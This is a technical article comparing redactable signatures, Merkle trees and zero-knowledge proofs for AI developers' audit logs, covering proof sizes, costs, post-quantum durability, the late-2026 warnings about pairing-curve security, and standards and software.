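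Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025), in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, designed a photograph signature that remains valid after cropping. The camera signs each block of the picture with a one-time key. A news site then adds up the signatures of the blocks it keeps to get a single short signature. The original signature grows with the picture, but this matters little because the camera sends it to the news site only once, while many readers download the cropped version.

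The same reasoning applies to a log, where a million separate 48-byte signatures would take up 48 megabytes on the developer's own disks, beside 2 gigabytes of entries. So an AI developer needs a short original signature less than the government archive that Tezuka and Tanaka had in mind did. Perazzo and colleagues' method also avoids the commitment key. But a dishonest developer could keep the one-time key and sign replacement entries later, and an anchor wouldn't reveal this because the signed key and dimensions would stay the same.

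### Unlinkable signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

A redacted signature in Sanders's scheme is four group elements, or 288 bytes on BLS12-381, which is shorter than in Tezuka and Tanaka's. Its releases are unlinkable, so an auditor couldn't match one to an anchored original. For ℓ entries, the public key contains about ℓ²/2 elements. That is 24 terabytes for a million entries, although a verifier needs only 144 megabytes of it. Sanders notes that a later scheme has the same features and a much shorter key.

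General zero-knowledge proofs are more flexible than any redactable signature. A developer could use one to prove that every removed body contained a patient number in a standard format, without revealing the numbers. Perazzo and colleagues note that proof systems for images can allow scaling, compression and blurring as well as cropping, but they consider the proofs too large and too slow to verify. Some proof systems produce proofs of only a few hundred bytes, but the prover has to do far more computation. For 10,000 removed entries of 2 kilobytes each, the developer would have to prove that 20 megabytes of text were hashed correctly, which is much slower than hashing the text normally. A developer might reserve this method for a few disputed removals.

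### A log with a million entries

Suppose a log has a million entries of 2 kilobytes each, or 2 gigabytes in all. The developer makes two releases, one that removes 10,000 entries scattered through the log and another that discloses only ten entries. The table shows how much proof data each release needs, excluding salts and, for the first two methods, the ordinary signature.

| Scheme | 10,000 entries removed | Ten entries disclosed | Public key |
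|---|---|---|---|
| Salted-hash list | 320 kB | 32 MB | Short |
| Merkle tree | Up to 320 kB | Up to 5.3 kB | Short |
| Derler and colleagues, for sets | 380 MB | 4.6 kB | Short |
| Tezuka and Tanaka | 480 bytes | 480 bytes | 144 MB |
| Sanders | 288 bytes | 288 bytes | 24 TB to redact, 144 MB to verify |
| Camenisch and colleagues | 2.6 kB | 2.6 kB | 144 MB |

Ten separate paths through the Merkle tree would take 6.4 kilobytes. The paths overlap near the root, so software that sends each hash only once needs at most 166 hashes, or 5.3 kilobytes.

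In the first release, 320 kilobytes of hashes add less than 0.02% to nearly 2 gigabytes of text. Salts for the 990,000 disclosed entries add another 15.8 megabytes, so the release grows by less than 1% in total. Tezuka and Tanaka's constant-size signature needs no salts, but to check this release the auditor has to download about 95 megabytes of the commitment key. An auditor therefore downloads more data with the constant-size signature for a single release, and starts to save data at about the sixth release of this size.

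These figures hold if the auditor's software recomputes the hashes of the disclosed entries. A standard SD-JWT credential always contains the full list of hashes, so it would add at least 32 megabytes to either release.

With any of these methods, the auditor must hash the disclosed entries, which takes a few seconds for 2 gigabytes. In Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme, the auditor must also expand a polynomial with 990,000 factors and do about as many multiplications in the second group. The redactor's work depends on the number of *removed* entries, so the first release requires about 10,000 group multiplications and the second almost a million. A developer using a Merkle tree would only need to look up 166 stored hashes for the second release.

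The methods also differ in what they show the auditor and what a recipient can do with a release.

| Scheme | Which entries are missing? | Can a recipient redact again? | Can the signer put two versions of an entry under one signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted-hash list or Merkle tree | Visible | Yes | No |
| Derler and colleagues, for sets | Hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Tezuka and Tanaka | Visible only through a header and stubs | No | Yes |

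### Whether stubs make the scheme redundant

A log arranged for auditors already has a header and a stub for every entry, and every release includes the header and all the stubs. If each stub contains a salted hash of its body, the developer can sign the header and stubs with an ordinary signature, then release or withhold each body independently. The auditor checks the signature, hashes the released bodies and compares the results with the stubs.

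In the six-entry log, the developer withholds bodies 3 and 5. The auditor needs two hashes for the missing bodies (64 bytes), four salts for the others (64 bytes) and an ordinary signature (64 bytes), for a total of 192 bytes, compared with 480 for the constant-size signature. An evaluator can also withhold further bodies from the public without asking the developer for a new witness.

Storing a salted hash of each body in its stub adds 32 megabytes for a million entries, and a release with few bodies has to include nearly all of the hashes. The developer could avoid this by putting the hashes into a Merkle tree instead and signing its root together with a hash of the header and stubs. A release with all the stubs and ten bodies would then need at most 5.3 kilobytes of hashes. If each stub is 50 bytes long, the stubs alone come to 50 megabytes, so replacing the Merkle proof with a 48-byte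 witness would not noticeably shrink the release.

For an audit log in which readers must see every gap, the constant-size signature therefore adds very little. A Merkle tree also protects the auditor better against a dishonest signer, because each place in the tree can hold only one body. The developer's main loss in using a tree is perfect hiding.

### Where a constant-size signature still helps

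The saving is larger when recipients don't need the stubs and the disclosed entries are very short. Suppose a developer logs a million test scores of 20 bytes each and sends every customer a different selection of 100. Each selection takes up 2 kilobytes. A Merkle proof for 100 scattered entries can take 42.5 kilobytes, plus 1.6 kilobytes of salts. Tezuka and Tanaka's signature takes 480 bytes, or 160 if the developer signs C with an ordinary 64-byte signature. For a million customers, the Merkle proofs and salts can total 44 gigabytes, while the signatures total less than half a gigabyte.

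The developer would have to avoid doing a million group multiplications for each customer. It could compute a witness for every score once, store the witnesses in 48 megabytes, and use the merging formula to combine the 100 it needs each time. Each customer would need only about 10 kilobytes of the commitment key.

Constant-size signatures have only a slight advantage for a single long entry. A Merkle proof with its salt and signature takes 720 bytes, which is small compared with a 2-kilobyte entry.

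A developer may also want to hide how many entries a log has, for example when showing one customer the record of an incident without revealing how many other incidents it logged that day. The set commitment hides the number of entries, up to the key's limit. A Merkle proof reveals the depth of the tree, from which a reader can estimate the number. The developer can prevent this by always padding the tree to the same size with dummy entries and placing the real ones at random. Hashing a million dummies takes little time, so hiding the number of entries is a weak reason to adopt pairings.

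Proofs of absence are a better reason to use a constant-size scheme. The set commitment lets a developer prove in 144 bytes that none of 50 forbidden datasets is in the log. With a Merkle tree, the developer would usually sort the entries and show the two neighbours on either side of where the missing item would be. A proof for 50 datasets would need up to 100 neighbours and would reveal something about each neighbour.

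Perfect hiding may matter for medical records that have to stay secret for decades, because it protects them even if someone later finds a weakness in the hash function used for the salted hashes.

### How long the evidence lasts

Anyone with a quantum computer that could compute discrete logarithms could forge witnesses for old logs, although the removed entries would stay hidden. Neither an outside anchor nor a quantum-resistant signature on C would prevent this, because a forged witness verifies against the original C.

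A Merkle root that an outsider already holds is more durable than a signature. Even if an attacker could forge the developer's signature, the root would still commit the developer to every entry as long as the hash function remained secure. No known quantum attack comes close to finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash.

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) studies this risk for AI records in medicine and finance, where organisations often keep audit logs for ten years or more. An attacker could copy the records today and forge new ones once a quantum computer is available. A dishonest AI developer could forge records even more easily, since it already has the logs and the signing key.

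Kao describes three ways to protect such records. New records can have both an ordinary and a quantum-resistant signature. The operator can sign old records again with a quantum-resistant key, or put batches of them into Merkle trees and sign only the roots. Re-signing works only if nobody altered the records beforehand, so an auditor would want to check that the records match an earlier anchor.

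Quantum-resistant signatures are much longer than ordinary ones. Kao's comparison includes these:

| Signature scheme | Signature size | Signatures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (not quantum-resistant) | 64 bytes | 35,000 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 5,000 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 5 |

Signing each of a million entries with ML-DSA-65 would add 3.3 gigabytes, more than the entries themselves. With a Merkle tree, one signature covers them all. A developer that signs one batch a day could use SLH-DSA, whose signatures would take up just 2.9 megabytes a year. Its security depends only on hash functions, which the Merkle tree already relies on.

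Signature schemes based on newer mathematics may have undiscovered weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. According to the statement, these flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in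 the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show that pairings are affected. But three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and listed pairing-based cryptography among the methods organisations should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the list that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He pointed out that BLS12-381 is in this range, because its groups have a 255-bit order despite the number in its name.

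Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the same list implied. The NSA's earlier guidance already included the recommended alternatives, so the agency might have published the same list even without a new attack. Hurst added that the public wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

The Ethereum community then gave more direct warnings. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported on 6 December that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considered BLS12-381 to be in a "comfortable security range" and thought nation states might be able to attack it. The same day, Abrams' *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reported the foundation's warning that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash. The foundation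 considered the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. The warning probably concerns BN254, because Tornado Cash uses these older pairing groups. Perpetual Powers of Tau produced its longest key for them.

Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms in these groups could make false witnesses, even without a quantum computer. Larger pairing groups might restore the security margin, but they would lengthen the signature and the commitment key and require a new ceremony. A developer that already uses the set commitment could also put salted hashes of the same elements into a Merkle tree and anchor its root now. Auditors could then check later releases against the root if the pairing groups were broken.

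### Standards and software

The standard ISO/IEC 23264-2:2024 contains six mechanisms, including the hash tree, the constant-size RSA scheme and a scheme by Derler and colleagues, but not Tezuka and Tanaka's. It gives each mechanism an official identifier and provides numerical examples for testing software. A developer that chose Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme would have to write its own specification and persuade auditors to accept it.

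No public implementation of the scheme is known. Libraries for BLS12-381 supply the group arithmetic and pairings, but a developer would still have to write the rest and have experts check it. By contrast, SD-JWT and Merkle trees already have open-source libraries.

Some companies already build AI audit records from ordinary hashes and signatures. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a design based on work at Codebat Technologies. Each record holds one signature and a fixed number of hashes, which can cover items such as the inputs, outputs and configuration. "Constant-size" here means that every record has the same length, however large the event was. With eight hashes and an Ed25519 signature, a record is 320 bytes, so a million records take up 320 megabytes.

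Kao reported in 2025 that a Rust implementation took about 28 microseconds to generate a record in tests. The security theorems show that nobody can make two different logs with the same final hash without breaking the hash function. An operator can still keep two logs with different final hashes, so auditors need an outside anchor.

Because each field has its own hash, a developer could show an auditor which configuration it used while withholding the input. The published algorithms would first need to add salts, so that a reader couldn't test guesses about a withheld field, and to change the verification procedure, which requires the whole event.
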